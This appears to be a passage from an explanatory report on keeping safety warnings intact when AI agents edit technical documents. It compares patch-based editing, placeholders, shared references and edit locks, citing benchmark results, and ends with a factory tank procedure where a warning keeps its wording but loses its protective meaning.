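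Training a model to edit text instead of rewriting it can help with some tasks. *Reviser* (2026) compares small models trained on the same data to do one or the other. When the task was to make sentences more neutral, the rewriters scored 49 and 57, depending on their size, because they changed text they should have kept. The editors scored 67 and 69, but returning every sentence untouched would have scored 69. The rewriters were better at correcting grammar.

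A method can also score high on preservation because its edits fail. In a test on 64 Wikipedia passages, *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) found that a search-and-replace method preserved the source well largely because only 11% of its edits took effect. A buyer should ask how often an agent completes the request as well as how much text it preserves.

### PatchWrite: small edits with rollback

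Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, combines patches with automatic checks. The system revises scientific papers that AI has drafted, in five steps:

1. The model sees the paper with numbered lines and proposes a replacement for one interval of at most 40 lines.
2. Software makes the change in a trial version.
3. It typesets the trial version and looks for serious errors.
4. It checks that every citation is already in the paper or its list of sources, and that every reported result is in the experimental log.
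5. If all the checks pass, the trial version becomes the current one. Otherwise, the software discards it and keeps the last good version.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in each of 24 short articles, making 192 repair jobs. Each article also contained an unrelated sentence about a model with 12 layers. PatchWrite preserved that sentence every time, for a score of 1.00, while rewriting the whole section scored 0.00.

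Yang scripted both kinds of edit, and the script for the whole-section rewrite always changed 12 layers to 16. As Yang acknowledges, the contrast between them therefore tests the mechanism but doesn't measure how often a real model would make that mistake.

Yang then had two language models propose the edits, and 92% to 98% of the accepted edits preserved the sentence. Most of the losses probably came from one planted fault that put broken mathematical formatting into that sentence. With Kimi K2.6, for example, 14 accepted edits lost the original sentence, and 14 failed to repair that fault. Kimi sometimes left the number 12 formatted as a formula, so the number remained but the stored text no longer matched.

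The other model, Qwen3.7-plus, at first produced an acceptable edit in only 75% of jobs. All 48 failures were attempts to delete a line, which the edit format didn't allow. After Yang told the model to turn the line into a comment instead, the software accepted all 192 edits.

These failures matter because PatchWrite normally responds to a rejected edit by rewriting the whole section to finish the job. If an edit to the tank procedure fails, a factory's software should instead keep the old file and notify someone.

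PatchWrite also has no list of protected passages. Forty lines could easily include the lockout warning and several steps around it, and changing "shall" to "should" would pass both the typesetting and number checks. Yang is affiliated with Solus, the company that uses PatchWrite in its writing product, and there appears to be no independent test of PatchWrite.

### Why tools did not help in DELEGATE-52

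Results from DELEGATE-52 seem to conflict with the case for patches. Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which would have allowed targeted changes. After 20 interactions, all four scored lower with the tools than without them, by six points on average.

| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Edits made only by writing out files |
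|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 49% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 47% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 81% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 75% |

The models could choose how to edit, and they often regenerated whole files by writing them out by hand. The two models that did this most often lost eight or nine points, while the other two lost about three. But four models are too few to establish the cause, especially as the two that lost more were also the weaker ones.

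With tools, the models also made roughly eight to 12 calls per task and took in two to five times as much text. Unneeded text lowered scores in the same benchmark. Many of its tasks, such as splitting a ledger by category, reorganise the whole document, so small patches don't suit them.

The experiment therefore shows that giving a model the option of making targeted edits isn't enough. It didn't test software that accepts only patches. To get the guarantee in the table, a factory has to remove the agent's other ways of writing to the file, including running code, or check everything it writes through them.

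### Placeholders

A placeholder is a short marker that stands in for a passage while the model edits the rest:

1. Software cuts the lockout warning out of the procedure, stores it in a table, and puts {W1} in its place.
2. The model edits the procedure with the marker in it.
3. Software checks that {W1} appears exactly once in the result.
4. It then replaces the marker with the stored warning.

Translators use a similar method for formatting. *CzechDocs* (2026) describes replacing a document's tags with short placeholders, which the translation model must copy to the right positions.

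A model can lose a placeholder and still write a fluent sentence. *From Tool Use to Technological Agency* (2026) gives an invented teaching example in which the model translates "Delete {count} files?" into Catalan as a question about whether to delete the selected files. The user no longer sees how many files will be deleted. An automatic check flags the missing placeholder.

Lost placeholders can be rare. When *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) used placeholders in machine translation, 164 texts, or 0.24%, still failed the automatic checks after a second attempt. Those checks also covered translation quality, so fewer texts may have lost placeholders.

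The software shouldn't guess what a damaged marker meant. *PromptGraph* (2026) uses markers to keep private information away from an online model. It restores a passage only if the marker matches an entry in a local table and passes further checks. Otherwise the marker stays unresolved. In a safety procedure, an unresolved marker means a missing warning, so it should stop the document's release.

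Replacing the warning with a marker also hides its content from the agent. An agent that can't see "The stop button does not isolate the motor" might add a step telling technicians to press stop before they open the hatch. The factory can avoid this by giving the agent a separate, read-only copy of the warning. The agent might then type out the warning instead of using the marker, but the third step would catch that.

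### Warnings stored once and inserted by reference

DITA, an open standard for technical documentation, allows a permanent version of the same idea. A writer stores the warning in a shared file, and each procedure contains a reference to it. Publishing software inserts the warning when it produces the page or PDF. An agent with write access only to the procedure can't change the shared wording.

Keeping the warning in a shared file also helps with legitimate changes, because the safety manager can correct it once for every procedure that uses it. A mistake in the file would reach all of those procedures too, so the file needs at least as much review as they do.

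The agent can still delete or move the reference. It could also label the reference as applying to only one edition of the manual, and the publishing software would then leave the warning out of the others. The factory therefore has to check the published document as well as the source files.

Shared wording may also fit some equipment badly. If ten tanks use one warning, it can include an instruction to lock "isolator 2" only if that number is right for all ten. Writers can make the number a variable that each procedure fills in, but the agent may then be able to edit the number.

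### Locks that reject an edit

A lock is a rule that software applies before it accepts a change. Suppose the lockout warning occupies lines 12 and 13. If a lock covers lines *a* to *b* and an edit would replace lines *i* to *j*, the two overlap when

*i* ≤ *b* and *j* ≥ *a*.

If a warning is on lines 12 and 13, the software rejects any edit that includes either line. A replacement for lines 10 to 12 would fail, while one for lines 14 and 15 would go through. If the agent inserts three lines above the warning, the warning moves to lines 15 and 16, and the software has to move the lock with it. Identifying the locked passage by name instead of line number avoids this problem.

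Research systems already apply similar rules to other material. *Editing as Language* (2026) lets an agent trim and rewrite the record of its own work, but its software prevents any edit to the block that contains the agent's basic instructions. In *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026), the model's edit commands can point only to text after a boundary marker, so the model can't change anything before it. This restriction doesn't ensure that the model edits the remaining text correctly. The largest models in that study produced valid commands about 91% of the time but restored the exact original text in only 5% of tests.

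Locking whole files is simpler. *FML-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, lets agents change only the files on a list. But it replaces the entire contents of any listed file under 500 lines, so it doesn't protect individual sentences in that file. A factory using this method would have to keep its warnings in separate, locked files.

Microsoft Word lets an author lock a passage against editing and deletion. The lock works only within Word, so a program that edits the file directly can ignore it. An effective lock has to block an AI agent's changes to protected text before they reach the only copy that the factory will issue.

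Restricting an agent's tools can make it much less useful. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with office files, checking both the requested changes and specified parts outside the request. GPT-5.5 passed 67% of the tasks when it had guides to each file format and could write and run its own programs, but only 14% when it was limited to a fixed set of document commands. CODESTRUCT's commands, however, improved results, so tool design matters more than the number of restrictions.

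Letting the agent edit a copy freely and applying the lock at the end may work better. Software checks the hash of each protected passage and discards the copy if any passage has changed. The agent can use whatever tools work best, and the factory still never issues a file with an altered warning. But a single change to a protected passage can cause an otherwise good edit to be thrown away. No published test appears to compare the two kinds of lock on safety documents.

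### A preserved warning in changed surroundings

Suppose the tank procedure contains three locked warnings, and the supervisor asks an agent to reorganise the steps. Afterwards, the wording of the warnings is unchanged.

| Locked warning | What the agent changed nearby | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Before opening the hatch, switch off the agitator at its isolator and lock the isolator in the off position." | It moved the step "Open the hatch" from below the warning to above it. | Technicians read the warning after they have opened the hatch. |
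| "Do not open the hatch until you have completed step 6." | It split an earlier step in two, so "Vent the tank" is now step 7. | Technicians can obey the warning and open a tank that is still under pressure. |
| "Stop the test if the pressure exceeds the limit in step 9." | It changed the limit in step 9 from 9 bar to 12 bar. | The warning now allows a pressure that the engineer never approved. |

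A hash of each warning would match in all three cases. PatchWrite had a similar problem in one of its live tests, when Qwen replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different sentence. The check accepted the real citation because it was in the paper's list of sources.

The factory therefore needs an additional check on the connection between each warning and the steps it concerns. When the safety manager approves a warning, software should record a permanent name for each of those steps, along with the approved actions and limits. After every edit, it should confirm that:

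1. the warning still comes immediately before the step it governs;
2. any step number in the warning still leads to the same step;
3. the actions and limits in those steps still match the approved ones.

If any of these checks fails, an engineer who knows the tank should read the warning and the steps together, in the layout that technicians will see. Automatic cross-references can solve the numbering problem by generating each step number at publication, but they don't help when someone moves a step or sets a new limit.

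The factory could instead lock each step together with its warning. That is easier to enforce, though even a spelling correction in the step would then need the safety manager's approval.

Software can check only the connections that somebody has recorded. Suppose the agent adds a later step, "If the paddle sticks, switch the isolator back on and run the agitator briefly." The lockout warning is intact and still comes just before "Open the hatch", so all three checks pass. But a technician who follows the new step could start the agitator while a colleague is inside the tank. The engineer therefore has to read the whole procedure after a reorganisation.
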